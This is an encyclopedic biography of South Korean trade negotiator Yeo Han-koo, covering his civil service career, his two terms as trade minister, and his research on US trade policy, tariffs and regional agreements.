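# Yeo Han-koo: career trade official and twice South Korea's trade minister

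## Education and civil service career, 1988–2021

Yeo Han-koo (여한구, born in Seoul on 14 November 1969) is a South Korean trade negotiator who served twice as Minister for Trade, from August 2021 to May 2022 under President Moon Jae-in and again from June 2025 under President Lee Jae-myung. Lee dismissed him in August 2026, as reported in The Korea Times' *Korea's chief trade negotiator sacked amid growing US tariff pressure* (2026), and a week later gave the job to Park Jung-sung, another career trade official. Before his first term, Yeo had been an official for nearly 28 years, most of them at the trade ministry, with four years at the World Bank Group and two postings to the president's office.

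### The office of Minister for Trade

The English title "Minister for Trade" is misleading because someone else heads the ministry. It stands for 통상교섭본부장, the head of the trade negotiations office inside the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy (since renamed the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources). KoreaWho's *Yeo Han-koo*, a short online profile, puts the trade post at vice-minister level, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top office names technocrat as chief trade negotiator* (2025) lists Yeo's second appointment among vice-ministerial ones. The same article wrongly describes him as a former Minister of Trade, Industry and Energy, an easy mistake in English-language coverage.

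A president can also fill the post without a confirmation hearing or a vote in parliament, according to The Korea Times' *Lee appoints senior trade official Park Jung-sung as new trade minister* (2026).

The job is wider than its Korean name suggests. As minister, Yeo oversaw trade talks, the screening of foreign investment, and export controls (rules that ban or require a licence for selling certain goods and technology abroad), according to *Han-koo Yeo*, a biography from the Brussels research institute Bruegel. The December 2024 decree on the organisation of the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy has an article on the Office of the Minister for Trade, followed by articles on a trade policy bureau, a bureau for international trade relations, an office of trade negotiations and an office of international trade and investment.

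South Korean governments have moved the trade minister's office between ministries. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the office began in 1998 as part of that ministry, which was renamed the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade. In 2013 President Park Geun-hye's government transferred trade to the industry ministry. The National Assembly set up the present office there on 20 July 2017. The official reason, according to Son Gyeon-jeong of the legal news site LawFact, was to strengthen the country's capacity to negotiate as protectionism spread. In March 2022, at a forum hosted by the foreign ministry, a former vice foreign minister was still arguing that trade belonged under that ministry, Lee Ji-eun reported in *Trade is the Soul of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*.

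From 1998 to 2013, Yeo belonged to a ministry that took part in trade negotiations but did not lead them.

### Seoul, the air force and Harvard, 1988–2004

Most of the dates below come from a CV in the Korea Society's *Interview with ROK Trade Minister Han-Koo Yeo*, a page for a March 2022 event in New York. The CV, from his first term as minister, is the most detailed account of his career and gives the months he started and left nearly every post.

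Yeo studied business administration at Seoul National University from 1988 to 1992. He passed the 36th Higher Civil Service Examination, the competitive test for entry to the upper grades of the bureaucracy, in the year he graduated, according to *Who is Yeo Han-koo?* (Kim, Korea Herald, 2021). He joined the ministry in December 1993, in the division for small and medium-sized enterprises. Fifteen months later he left for compulsory military service and spent more than three years as an air force officer, handling public affairs and personnel at the joint Korean and US air command. He returned to the ministry in July 1998 and worked in the Industrial Policy Division for two years.

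Yeo then spent four years at Harvard, where he earned a master's in public administration from the Kennedy School (2000–02), a certificate from the law school's international tax programme (2000–01), and an MBA from the business school (2002–04).

KoreaWho also lists a master's in public administration from Seoul National University. The degree is missing from Yeo's own CV, which includes even the one-year tax certificate, and from Asia Economy's *Yeo Hyeongu, Director General for Trade Negotiations*, which goes back as far as his high school. He may have enrolled and not finished, or KoreaWho may have counted the Harvard degree twice. It is safer to credit him with one bachelor's degree from Seoul and two master's degrees from Harvard.

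### Investment, climate and the World Bank, 2004–2014

Back in Seoul in May 2004, Yeo worked on attracting foreign investment, first as a deputy director in the promotion division and then in the Foreign Investment Policy Division. The CV's dates for these two jobs overlap between May and August 2005, probably by mistake.

His first posting to the president's office ran from February 2006 to April 2007. He was a director in the bureau for the international economy and industrial policy at the secretariat of the National Economic Advisory Council, which advises the president. South Korea and the United States negotiated their original free trade agreement, KORUS, over almost exactly the same period, and it took effect in March 2012. His biographers credit him with helping to amend KORUS a decade after those talks, but none lists the original deal among his achievements. From September 2005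 to August 2008 he also taught part-time on a master's programme in foreign direct investment at the KDI School, a graduate school of public policy.

In April 2007 he moved to the ministry's Free Trade Agreement Division and, according to Asia Economy, headed its free trade team. Free trade negotiations with the European Union opened the next month. The Herald's Kim says Yeo took part in them, and the dates fit. However, the foreign ministry led the Korean side, so Yeo presumably handled the industry ministry's share of the work.

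The CV lists no government post between March 2008 and February 2009, only the part-time teaching, which ended in August 2008. Leave, training or an assignment too minor to list are all plausible explanations, since a new president had just taken office and was reorganising the ministries. None of the shorter biographies fills the gap.

His next known post, in February 2009, was in the Climate Change Policy Division. A year later he left for the World Bank Group, where he was a senior investment policy officer until February 2014. KEI, the Korea Economic Institute in Washington, cites his time in the bank's Investment Climate Department as evidence that he "worked on climate issues". The department's name doesn't support that claim, because "investment climate" is the bank's term for the laws and conditions that businesses face in a country. But part of his work did concern emissions. Asia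 Society's *Yeo Han-koo* describes him as on loan to the International Finance Corporation, the group's arm for private business, where he helped developing countries improve conditions for investors and build low-carbon industrial zones.

His early publications reflect the same interests. With Dante Roscini and Eric Werker he wrote a two-part Harvard Business School teaching case, dated April 2010, on the Kaesong Industrial Complex, a zone just inside North Korea where South Korean companies employed North Korean workers until Seoul shut it down in 2016. The CV also lists a chapter on low-carbon zones in the World Bank's *Special Economic Zones* (2011) and two books in Korean, a 2007 book about studying for an MBA at Harvard and a 2013 book whose title translates as "Why did they choose mobile phones instead of shoes?"

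### The TPP office and the trade bureaus, 2014–2017

Yeo rejoined the ministry in March 2014, at 44. It had by then taken over trade negotiations, the work he became known for. He led its Multilateral Trade Cooperation Division for five months, then moved to its office for the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement that the United States, Japan and ten other countries were negotiating.

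South Korea was not one of the twelve. It had announced an interest in joining in late 2013, when the talks were well advanced, and the members concluded the deal without it. Yeo's office therefore prepared from outside the talks, following the terms as they emerged, sounding out the members and working out what entry would require. He began as deputy chief and rose to chief, but the CV lists one span of dates for both posts (August 2014 to April 2016) and does not date the promotion. The twelve governments signed the TPP in February 2016, two months before he moved on. A year later President Donald Trump pulled the United States out, and the remaining eleven members signed a revised version, the CPTPP, in 2018.

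Yeo was director general of the FTA Policy Bureau for ten months from April 2016. In that time, South Korea concluded negotiations on a free trade agreement with five Central American countries: Costa Rica, El Salvador, Honduras, Nicaragua and Panama. Bruegel names him as chief negotiator for that deal, and he may have concluded the negotiations while in this post.

Yeo took over the Bureau of Trade Policy in February 2017, a month after the inauguration of Trump, who often said he disliked KORUS. That summer the United States asked for a special session of the joint committee that supervises the agreement, the first formal step towards reopening it. On 30 July Moon appointed Kim Hyun-chong, who as trade minister had led the original KORUS negotiation, to run the new trade office. *Impact Player*, a profile from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described the appointment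 as a sign that Seoul was preparing to respond. Inside Trade's *Korea's new trade minister vows aggressive posture in trade dealings* (2017) listed the American request among Kim's first tasks. Yeo's bureau would have been close to the preparation of the reply. He left for Washington in September, a few weeks into Kim's tenure.

### Washington, KORUS and steel, 2017–2019

The CV lists Yeo's rank at the embassy as minister counsellor. Other biographies call him commercial attaché or commercial counsellor, meaning the trade ministry's senior representative there. He stayed until March 2019, and two negotiations with the Trump administration took place during his eighteen months there.

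South Korea and the United States agreed on an outline of amendments to their free trade agreement, KORUS, in March 2018, signed the revised text that September and brought it into force on 1 January 2019. The changes were narrow and mostly favoured the United States, and South Korea's main gain was that the agreement survived. The United States extended its 25 percent tariff on Korean pickup trucks by twenty years, to 2041. Each American carmaker could sell 50,000 vehicles a year in South Korea that met US rather than Korean safety standards, up from 25,000.

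The other concerned steel. Section 232 is a US law that allows tariffs on imports judged to threaten national security, and in March 2018 Trump used it to impose a 25 percent tariff on foreign steel. In the same weeks as the KORUS outline, South Korea negotiated an exemption in exchange for a quota that limited its steel shipments to the US to 70 percent of their average for 2015 to 2017.

The Bruegel and Asia Society biographies both say that Yeo "was involved in" the two negotiations. Asia Economy describes him as "deeply involved" but gives no example. Both biographies call him chief negotiator elsewhere, so their weaker wording here is probably deliberate. Kim Hyun-chong was the minister responsible, and Yeo, as the ministry's representative on the ground, had a supporting role, though a useful one with an unpredictable counterpart. It helped him later, when Lee brought him back in 2025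 and the presidential spokesperson cited his experience of working with the Trump administration.

### Deputy minister and "chief negotiator", 2019–2020

In March 2019 Yeo returned to South Korea as Deputy Minister for Trade Negotiations, under Yoo Myung-hee, the country's first female trade minister. Most of the deals for which his biographers call him "chief negotiator" date from this period. The largest was the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a trade agreement among Asia-Pacific countries that includes China, Japan and South Korea. Fifteen governments agreed on its text in November 2019, after India dropped out, and signed it a year later, after Yeo had changed jobs.

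The agreement with Britain, signed in August 2019, largely carried over the terms of the EU deal so that trade would not be disrupted when Britain left the EU. Talks with Indonesia finished that November. Talks with the Philippines opened in June 2019 and were still under way when Yeo left the post in July 2020.

The dates support Bruegel's claim that Yeo was chief negotiator in these four cases, but he was not solely responsible for the agreements. RCEP took eight years, and others had largely written the text by the time he arrived in March 2019. Several officials can truthfully claim the role of chief negotiator for the same treaty, and CSIS's *Yoo Myung-hee* also credits Yoo, who had held senior trade posts from 2015, with leading many negotiations as South Korea's chief negotiator.

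Yeo did not negotiate the CPTPP, although Asia Society lists it among the agreements for which he was a chief negotiator. South Korea was not among the eleven countries that wrote and signed it, and the government's bid to join came only later, when he was minister. Bruegel's list of his negotiations is otherwise the same but omits the CPTPP, which Bruegel mentions as a subject of his research. He certainly worked on joining as an official, and Asia Society's description may refer to the TPP office or to the later bid.

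Bruegel, Asia Society and Korea JoongAng Daily describe Yeo's work in Washington in nearly the same words, which suggests a common original, very likely supplied by Yeo or his office, so their agreement doesn't help confirm the account. The 2022 CV is a better source, partly because it gives posts and dates and lists no deals, but it can establish only where he was and when. Finding out which concessions he proposed, what he argued against in Seoul, or how much of a text was already agreed when he took it over would require delegation records and interviews with the negotiators on the other side.

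### The New Southern and New Northern Policies, 2020–2021

In July 2020 Yeo returned to the president's office as Moon's secretary for the New Southern and New Northern Policies. Through these policies, Moon sought to widen South Korea's economic ties beyond the four powers that dominate its diplomacy: the United States, China, Japan and Russia. The southern policy covered India and the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and aimed to raise relations with them to the level of those with the four powers (Nam, 2021, *Moon names new secretary for New Southern and Northern policies*). The northern policy covered Russia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, where Moon saw room for growth and a land route to Europe.

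The southern half of the job continued Yeo's earlier work. Indonesia and the Philippines belong to ASEAN, whose ten members at the time all signed RCEP four months after he started. The northern half was newer to him, since none of the agreements credited to him involves a country on the northern list. A presidential secretary advises and coordinates ministries but seldom signs anything, so this year left fewer records under his name than his negotiating posts did.

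He stayed until August 2021, when Moon made him Minister for Trade. Moon replaced him with Kim Jeong-hoi, who, like Yeo, had been deputy minister for trade negotiations just before taking the job.

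## First term as trade minister, 2021–2022

Yeo took office on 9 August 2021, according to Kim, with nine months of Moon's presidency left. Few trade agreements go from first talks to signature in that time, so he left much of what he announced to his successors. He also completed some work that others had begun, including RCEP, which he had worked on as deputy minister and which took effect for South Korea on 1 February 2022.

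### The five priorities

On 2 September 2021 Yeo chaired his first meeting of the Trade Promotion Committee, which coordinates trade policy among ministries. He presented five priorities: supply chains, technology, digital trade, vaccines and carbon neutrality. Joo reported in *Yeohan-gu, Director General of Trade Negotiations, "Will Pursue Active Technology Trade Strategy"* that each priority would have a task force to draft a detailed strategy for the committee's approval. The vaccine task force had started work on 30 August, and the others were to follow in September.

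Yeo's technology plan was the most specific. He said that new technologies such as AI and 5G were becoming closely tied to trade, and that the government would choose partner countries to suit each technology, propose more international standards and protect core technologies through export controls and investment screening. His main use of those tools was against Russia, six months later.

He covered the same five subjects on 7 February 2022 at Chatham House, a research institute in London. That morning he and the British trade secretary, Anne-Marie Trevelyan, had signed a memorandum on supply chains. It was Britain's first of its kind with an Asia-Pacific partner, according to techUK's *UK and South Korea sign an agreement to bolster supply chains*, and named semiconductors among the products concerned. Yeo said the two governments would jointly study which supply chains were critical.

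He also said that he and Trevelyan had decided to launch talks on upgrading the two countries' free trade agreement. He had negotiated the agreement in 2019, but now called its template outdated because it had only two provisions on electronic commerce and lacked modern investment rules. The talks formally launched in November 2023, when other ministers held both posts, according to the UK government's *UK-Republic of Korea joint statement, November 2023* (2023). The two sides have since concluded the upgrade.

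Yeo promoted South Korea as a global hub for vaccine production. Its factories were already making four types of COVID-19 vaccine, some under contracts with foreign drug companies that had little to do with trade diplomacy. He and the US Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, had agreed to seek results on the pandemic and on fishing subsidies at the World Trade Organization's ministerial conference in late 2021. The organisation postponed the conference when the Omicron variant appeared and held it in June 2022, a month after Yeo left office.

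The government as a whole set South Korea's new climate target, a 40 percent cut in emissions from 2018 levels by 2030. Yeo's concern was border carbon charges, like the one the European Union was preparing, which make importers pay for the emissions from producing their goods. He accepted the aim of stopping industry from moving to countries with weaker climate rules, but argued that exporters would face a tangle of new trade barriers if every country designed its own charge. He wanted the World Trade Organization and the OECD to work out a common approach to carbon pricing. They had not produced one by the time he left office.

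### The US request for chipmakers' data

Yeo also had an early dispute with Washington over semiconductors. In September 2021, during a global chip shortage, the US Commerce Department gave companies 45 days to answer a questionnaire about their supply chains. Kim (2021) reported in *Korea backs Samsung, SK over US moves for defense law* that Samsung Electronics and SK hynix faced 14 questions on matters such as inventories, planned production and customers' names. Answers were voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had said she would invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, if companies failed to share more. Samsung sources feared that the answers would weaken the company's position in price negotiations.

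Yeo told Tai in Paris on 5 October that the request was too broad and covered important trade secrets, and the ministry published his objection the next day, according to KED Global's *S.Korea shows rare unease against US request for Samsung data* (2021). Tai replied that the request aimed to relieve the shortage and that she would discuss Seoul's concerns with the responsible departments.

She made no concession and had no authority to withdraw the request. On 9 November both companies filed their answers but withheld data they considered trade secrets, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (2021). Yeo's objection may have made it easier for them to withhold the data, but the companies made that decision themselves.

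### Digital trade agreements

The digital priority produced the clearest results, partly because much of the preparation was complete when he arrived. South Korea wanted to join the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), a pact among Singapore, New Zealand and Chile on subjects such as electronic payments, digital identities, data protection and cross-border data flows. It completed its domestic procedures in August 2021, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to officially deliver intention to join DEPA* (2021). These included an economic study, public hearings and a report to the National Assembly, so most of the work must have been done under his predecessor, Yoo Myung-hee.

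Yeo's ministry applied to join the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) on 13 September 2021. In Paris on 5 October, the three members agreed to open negotiations and put Singapore in charge of the working group, according to *Minister Gan Kim Yong Participates in Meeting on the Digital Economy Partnership* (2021), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry. Talks began in January 2022 and were still at an early stage when Yeo left office. His successor, Ahn Duk-geun, substantially concluded them in June 2023, and the next minister, Cheong In-kyo, represented South Korea when the members welcomed its accession in May 2024. *Joint Press Release on the successful accession of the Republic of Korea*, from New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, calls South Korea DEPA's first new member.

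Yeo has a stronger claim to credit for South Korea's first digital agreement, with Singapore. The two countries concluded negotiations on 15 December 2021, and the agreement took effect in January 2023, under Ahn. The agreement covers electronic commerce, cybersecurity and equal treatment for digital products. Yeo presented it as support for exports of Korean dramas, music and games in an interview with Baek and Kim (2022), *Korea seeks role of 'linchpin' in solving supply chain challenges*. He raised a third idea, a digital pact with ASEAN, with the region's economic ministers in September 2021, but proposed only joint studies at that point.

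### Export controls on Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States imposed export controls that also applied to goods made in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) introduced two new foreign direct product rules for Russia. Under such a rule, a product made abroad with certain American technology or software can need a US licence even if it never passes through the United States.

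South Korean exporters were exposed to the restrictions because they rely on American technology and software, especially in electronics. The restrictions covered seven fields, including semiconductors, computers, telecommunications and aerospace. Washington exempted 32 countries that had adopted similar controls: the 27 members of the European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand. South Korea was not among them, and The Korea Times (2022) attributed this to the Moon government's delay in joining the sanctions.

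On 28 February, Seoul decided to block exports to Russia of strategic goods, which include items with military uses, and to review controls on other goods, according to the South Korean foreign ministry's *Korean Government's Decision Regarding Situation in Ukraine* (2022). At a working-level meeting on 1 March, US officials confirmed that phones, cars, washing machines and other consumer goods could still go to Russia without a licence unless the buyer had military ties. They also said companies could seek case-by-case approval for shipments to their own factories in Russia, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *S. Korea says mobile phones, other consumer goods not under US' export* (2022). These US assurances removed part of the threat to Korean companies before Yeo reached Washington.

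Yeo was in Mexico that day, where he and the country's economy minister agreed to resume free trade talks after 14 years. On 3 March he met Don Graves, the deputy commerce secretary, and Daleep Singh, a senior White House economic official, in Washington. Lee (2022) reported in *US Includes Korea in FDPR Exemption Countries... Begins Additional Export Controls (Update)* that the Americans agreed to add South Korea to the exempt list and Seoul promised to raise its export controls to a similar level. The exemption took effect on 4 March, eight days after the original rule.

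The exemption replaced American licensing under these rules with comparable Korean controls, so Korean companies still faced restrictions on what they could sell to Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Announces the Republic of Korea's Partnership on Export Controls for Russia* (2022) explains that Washington had its own reason to prefer this, because a partner's national law can restrict goods that contain no American technology and so fall outside the US rule. Yeo said the agreement reduced uncertainty for the companies.

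Bruegel's biography credits Yeo with leading the negotiations on Korea's controls against Russia. He held the meeting that settled the exemption, but the finance ministry's account begins earlier. Its first vice minister, Lee Eog-weon, had discussed the sanctions with Wally Adeyemo, the deputy treasury secretary, on 28 February, and the trade ministry then negotiated the technical details with the Commerce Department, according to Kim in *The Urgent Backstory of the FDPR Exception*. Lee compared the effort to a relay race. He had an interest in stressing his own role, and the Commerce Department, not the Treasury, wrote the rule. Still, the exemption depended on a government decision to tighten controls, which Yeo could help carry out but could not make alone.

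### Ten years of KORUS

Twelve days after those talks, Yeo returned to Washington for the tenth anniversary of KORUS, the trade agreement he had helped to preserve as an embassy official. Lee reported in *USTR Representative from the US Expects Expansion of Exports* that Yeo called the agreement a "booster shot" for the two economies and a core pillar of the relationship. To show how closely their supply chains had become linked, he cited Korean investments in the United States: the Hyundai and Kia plant in Georgia, Samsung's chip plant in Texas and LG's spending on electric-car batteries. The next day he and Tai visited a semiconductor wafer factory in Michigan, where SK Siltron, the factory's Korean owner, planned to invest $300 million.

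Seoul circulated figures for the anniversary showing that trade in goods between the two countries reached $169.1 billion in 2021, up 67.8 percent from 2011, and that South Korea's surplus nearly doubled, from $11.6 billion to $22.7 billion. The Korea Times (2022) printed these figures alongside Yeo's description of the agreement as a "game changer".

These figures make the agreement look somewhat more effective than it was. Trade rose 28.5 percent in 2021, according to Korean government data in Opportimes' *FTA between the US and South Korea*, so more than half of the ten-year increase came in a single year of recovery from the pandemic. Growth since 2011 also does not show how much trade there would have been without the agreement.

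Tai was cooler in *Remarks by Ambassador Katherine Tai to Mark the 10th Anniversary*. She said US exports of goods and services to South Korea had grown by just over 17 percent, to nearly $70 billion, probably using totals for 2020. She wanted the US to sell more cars and beef, and said that the benefits of trade had not reached everyone. She also praised Yeo as a "strong, dedicated partner". The two had agreed in Seoul the previous November to consult more closely on supply chains, new technologies and digital trade, and she linked those subjects to a larger American plan.

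### The early IPEF talks

That plan was the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF), a US-led arrangement for cooperation on matters such as supply chains and clean energy. Unlike a free trade agreement, it does not cut tariffs. Yeo said in December 2021 that South Korea was actively seeking to take part. He told Lee in *Government Strengthens CPTPP Cooperation with UK... Ministry of Industry Faces 'Trade Test'* that his side had held six rounds of consultations with Tai's office by mid-April 2022, and he called the framework a good opportunity. He also chaired a task force of officials and business representatives on joining the framework.

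His biographers' claim that he took part from the start is therefore fair if "the start" means consultations on what the framework would contain. President Joe Biden launched IPEF in Tokyo on 23 May 2022, two weeks after Yeo left office. South Korea joined as a founding participant under its new president, Yoon Suk-yeol, and Ahn led its side of the formal negotiations.

### The unfinished CPTPP bid

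IPEF mattered more because, as Yeo told his London audience, the United States was unlikely to rejoin the Pacific trade pact it had left in 2017. South Korea still had to decide whether to join that pact's successor, the CPTPP. Successive governments had hesitated, partly over relations with Japan. As a member, Japan could demand concessions on compensation for wartime forced labour or imports of food from Fukushima in return for entry, according to Taiwan Insight's *South Korea's Application to CPTPP, What Caused the Delay?* (2022). Applications from Britain, China and Taiwan in 2021 made waiting look less attractive.

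The finance minister, Hong Nam-ki, announced the start of the domestic process on 13 December 2021. Yeo made a large part of the public case for it. He told Baek and Kim that separate trade agreements were like buying a ticket for each ride at a theme park, while a large regional agreement was like an unlimited pass. The comparison applies best to supply chains, because a company can source parts from several member countries and still qualify for lower tariffs.

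Farmers and fishing groups expected membership mainly to hurt them. The Korea Rural Economic Institute estimated that it would reduce agricultural output by an average of 85.3 billion to 440 billion won a year over 15 years, or roughly $70 million to $360 million at the time. Lee reported from a meeting Yeo held with 15 organisations on 27 April that steel and textile exporters hoped to catch up with Japanese rivals in Mexico, Vietnam and Malaysia, while smaller makers of machinery, fine chemicals and car parts feared Japanese competition at home. Yeo promised support measures, and his ministry expected accession talks to take one to two years, which would leave time to prepare the measures.

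On 14 April, the day after a farmers' rally in Seoul, Yeo said that applying to join the CPTPP before the government left office was "fully possible". Ministers approved the plan the next day, but the government still had to report to the National Assembly and submit the application. Later that month, Yeo sought support from the ambassadors of ten of the eleven member countries. Japan's ambassador reportedly did not attend, according to Alchempro's *S Korea seeks regional partners' support for bid to join CPTPP* (2022).

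South Korea had still not applied to join the CPTPP when Moon's term ended on 9 May, although a Vietnamese army newspaper had reported in March that Hanoi welcomed its "application". In July, Yoon's government postponed its CPTPP report to the National Assembly, with farm groups protesting and the president's approval rating in the 30s, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Temporarily Holds Off on CPTPP Report to National Assembly*.

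Yeo returned to the question of CPTPP membership in his second term and in June 2026 chaired an advisory committee that discussed joining. On 27 August, two weeks after Yeo's dismissal, Finance Minister Koo Yun-cheol said the government would begin gathering public opinion before deciding whether to seek membership, according to The Korea Times' *Finance minister vows to expand trade network, review possible CPTPP membership* (2026). Hong had announced much the same step in December 2021.

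## Research and published views, 2022–2025

Yeo left office in May 2022 and spent the next three years teaching and writing. He taught trade, negotiation and economic security as a visiting professor at Seoul National University's business school and became a non-resident distinguished fellow of the Asia Society Policy Institute, according to Asia Society. In June 2023 he joined the Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE), a research institute in Washington, and was still there when Lee made him minister again two years later.

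Bruegel and Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea appoints ex-trade chief Yeo Han-koo as new trade minister* (2025) both describe Yeo as a senior fellow at PIIE. He was also a visiting professor in Seoul, though his biographies do not include the dates.

Yeo did not speak for a government during these years, so his publications are good evidence of his opinions. They are much weaker evidence of his conduct in office, before or afterwards, because a minister carries out a president's policy and negotiates with people who can refuse.

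### The working paper with Alan Wolff

Yeo's main publication at PIIE was *Korea's trade policy agenda in an uncertain US trade environment* (Wolff and Yeo 2024), written with Alan Wolff, a former deputy director-general of the World Trade Organization (WTO). In it, they advised Seoul on how a mid-sized American ally should prepare for changes in US trade policy. The paper came out on 24 July 2024, a little over three months before the US presidential election.

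The largest risk was Trump's return. He had promised a 10 percent tariff on imports from every country and more than 60 percent on Chinese goods. According to Asia Economy's article on the paper, *US PIIE "Korea, with increased investment in the US, should demand exemption"*, Yeo predicted that a second Trump administration would care less about renegotiating KORUS than about expiring tax cuts, China and the 2026 review of the US trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. The main issue for South Korea would be whether it could avoid the 10 percent tariff. Yeo also expected pressure on exchange rates, since tariffs alone could not close the US trade deficit. He expected more continuity if the Democrats won, but thought both parties would keep using subsidies and trade rules to bring factories home and contain China.

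The newspaper attributes all of this to Yeo, although the paper has two authors. The eight recommendations are certainly joint. Wolff and Yeo advised South Korea to:

- invest more in the United States in key industries;
- sign formal agreements with Washington to support each other's essential security interests, for example in semiconductors, batteries, critical minerals and vaccine production;
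- settle the dispute over Section 232 steel tariffs and look into joining talks on low-carbon steel;
- strengthen cooperation between the two defence industries, including in shipbuilding;
- join the CPTPP;
- turn IPEF into concrete projects with firm commitments;
- keep supporting the WTO;
- diversify towards developing countries, and help African governments carry out their continental free trade agreement.

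The proposal on semiconductors and minerals reflected Yeo's view that Washington would not return to broad trade agreements such as the TPP, and that the two governments should therefore make narrower ones, industry by industry. South Korea had reason to want firm terms because its chipmakers had faced the American demand for data in 2021 and, in 2022, US limits on the equipment they could send to their plants in China.

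In a later paper of his own, Yeo noted that IPEF contained no binding commitments, partly because the US government had concluded it without congressional approval. A semiconductor agreement made the same way would have the same weakness.

On defence, he wanted South Korea and the United States to quickly finish negotiating a Reciprocal Defense Procurement Agreement. Under such agreements, the United States exempts the partner country's companies from its "Buy American" rules and treats them like domestic suppliers. He argued that the United States needed the agreement because it had fallen far behind China in steelmaking and shipbuilding, and South Korea was strong in both.

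The steel recommendation concerned the 2018 quota, which Yeo had worked on at the embassy and was still seeking to improve on six years later.

### Investment, the trade surplus and tariffs

Trump tends to judge a trading partner by its surplus with the United States. A participant in a January 2024 discussion, reported in Asia Economy's *US-Korea FTA Revision Leads to 2.5 Times Increase in Trade Surplus*, said the US deficit with South Korea had risen from $17.9 billion in 2017 to $44.5 billion in 2023. The speaker, anonymous under the event's rules, warned that the increase could expose South Korea to new trade barriers.

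Yeo wanted Seoul to explain the surplus as a result of Korean companies doing what Washington had asked. As they moved supply chains away from China, they invested heavily in the United States, and he argued that this investment raised both exports and the surplus. A Korean company building a battery plant in Georgia, for example, usually orders much of its machinery, and later many of its components, from suppliers in Korea, and these orders count as Korean exports. Yeo concluded that the United States should exempt Korea, its KORUS partner, from the general tariff. He warned that a sudden change of policy could interrupt factory building, job creation and the shift away from China.

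Investment figures are consistent with this. The Korea Economic Institute of America (2025) cites estimates that South Korean companies have invested more than $160 billion in the United States since 2017, including $114 billion in the most recent three years. Investment and the surplus rose together, but that does not show how much of one caused the other. A participant in the January discussion pointed out that car exports were also high in 2023. Exports of finished cars from South Korea are not a result of building a factory in Georgia.

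The argument is also awkward to make to Trump, because he wants a smaller deficit and would have to welcome investment on the grounds that it explains a larger one. The effect could fade, since orders for machinery fall once a plant is running and its output may then replace some imports. But orders for components can last as long as the plant does.

Jeffrey Schott, another senior fellow at PIIE, raised a more basic objection at a conference that PIIE and a Korean business federation held in Seoul on 26 November 2024, three weeks after Trump won the election. He said that US tariffs would not distinguish between allies and adversaries and could hit South Korea despite KORUS. Asia Economy covered the conference in *US Peterson Institute Director*. PIIE's president, Adam Posen, was more hopeful. He thought that the real targets were China and Mexico, that tariffs on countries like South Korea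 would serve mainly as a bargaining tool, and that South Korea should invest more. A Korean researcher estimated that a general tariff could cut exports to the United States by up to $15.8 billion, or 13.6 percent.

Yeo reportedly said he expected difficulties under Trump, but also an opportunity for Korean companies to reform, become more resilient and move to a system that combined exports with investment.

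Yeo had partly allowed for Schott's objection in July, when he said that Washington might use the 10 percent tariff as leverage against countries with large surpluses. He answered that tariffs on allies would hurt American industry, but a US president who disagreed could impose them anyway.

Schott was right about the tariffs. In April 2025 the United States announced a 25 percent tariff on a broad range of South Korean goods. It excluded cars, semiconductors and steel because those products already faced separate tariffs or soon would, the Korea Times reported. By then Hyundai had put $5.4 billion into an electric-car plant in Georgia, and SK had joined Ford in an $11.4 billion battery project in Kentucky and Tennessee, according to CSIS's *U.S.-ROK Negotiations*. South Korea received no exemption despite these investments and KORUS. Seoul could still bargain with new investment, and in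 the 2025 tariff deal it promised more in return for a lower rate.

On 3 June 2025, Yeo appeared on Bloomberg television as a PIIE fellow to discuss the outlook for South Korea's economy and trade after Lee's election, according to a Harvard Kennedy School notice (2025). Lee appointed him a week later.

### Semiconductors and American subsidies

Yeo viewed American industrial policy more favourably than his first public comments on it suggest. On 28 February 2023 the US Commerce Department published the first conditions for subsidies under the CHIPS Act, which set aside $52 billion for chipmaking in the United States. Recipients would have to accept limits on expanding in China, share some of their profits and provide affordable childcare. Yeo told the Financial Times that the clause on excess profits seemed "problematic" and might set a worrying precedent for other countries, according to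 Tech Wire Asia's *South Korea views the US Chips Act as a drag* (2023).

Samsung was building a $17 billion plant in Texas at the time, and SK had pledged $15 billion for chip research and packaging. Both also made chips in China under one-year exemptions from American export controls. Yeo's successor, Ahn Duk-geun, objected to more of the conditions than Yeo did. Ahn's ministry complained that the conditions would increase uncertainty, intrude on companies' management and technology rights, and make the United States less attractive to investors.

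By October 2024 Yeo was calling US industrial policy "quite effective, at least up to this point". Wendy Cutler, who had led the American side in the original KORUS talks, interviewed him for the Asia Society Policy Institute, where both had posts (Cutler 2024, *Mr. Han-koo Yeo on Asia's Trade & Investment Landscape*). He said the CHIPS Act and the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidised clean energy and electric cars, had drawn companies from South Korea, Japan and Taiwan into the United States. Southeast Asia and India were also gaining, he added, as production spread out from China.

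His positions are consistent, since he had objected to one condition and not to the subsidies. But he did not discuss with Cutler what South Korea might lose when its leading companies build their newest plants abroad.

Cutler asked whether Asian countries would retaliate against new US tariffs. Yeo said China definitely would, but countries that depend on American military protection would also have to weigh their security. He did not recommend a response. South Korea depends on that protection, and Yeo would be in much the same position as a negotiator eight months later.

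### Supply chains and regional agreements

Yeo set out his wider views most fully in a paper he wrote alone for a research group led by the Japan Economic Foundation, shortly before the US election of November 2024. *Reimagining Plurilateral Trade Agreements in the Indo-Pacific* argued that the WTO was failing at making rules, monitoring them and settling disputes, and that reform would take too long. It argued that groups of willing countries should go ahead with "plurilateral" agreements, which bind only the countries that join. Yeo called this a second-best option.

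His main evidence was the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, in which 29 countries agreed to abolish tariffs on computers and similar products. By 2015 it had grown to 50 countries and covered almost $1.3 trillion of trade a year. But members of that agreement extend their tariff cuts to every WTO member, while CPTPP and RCEP members reserve theirs for one another. Its success is therefore weak evidence against critics' fear that regional agreements will split world trade into blocs.

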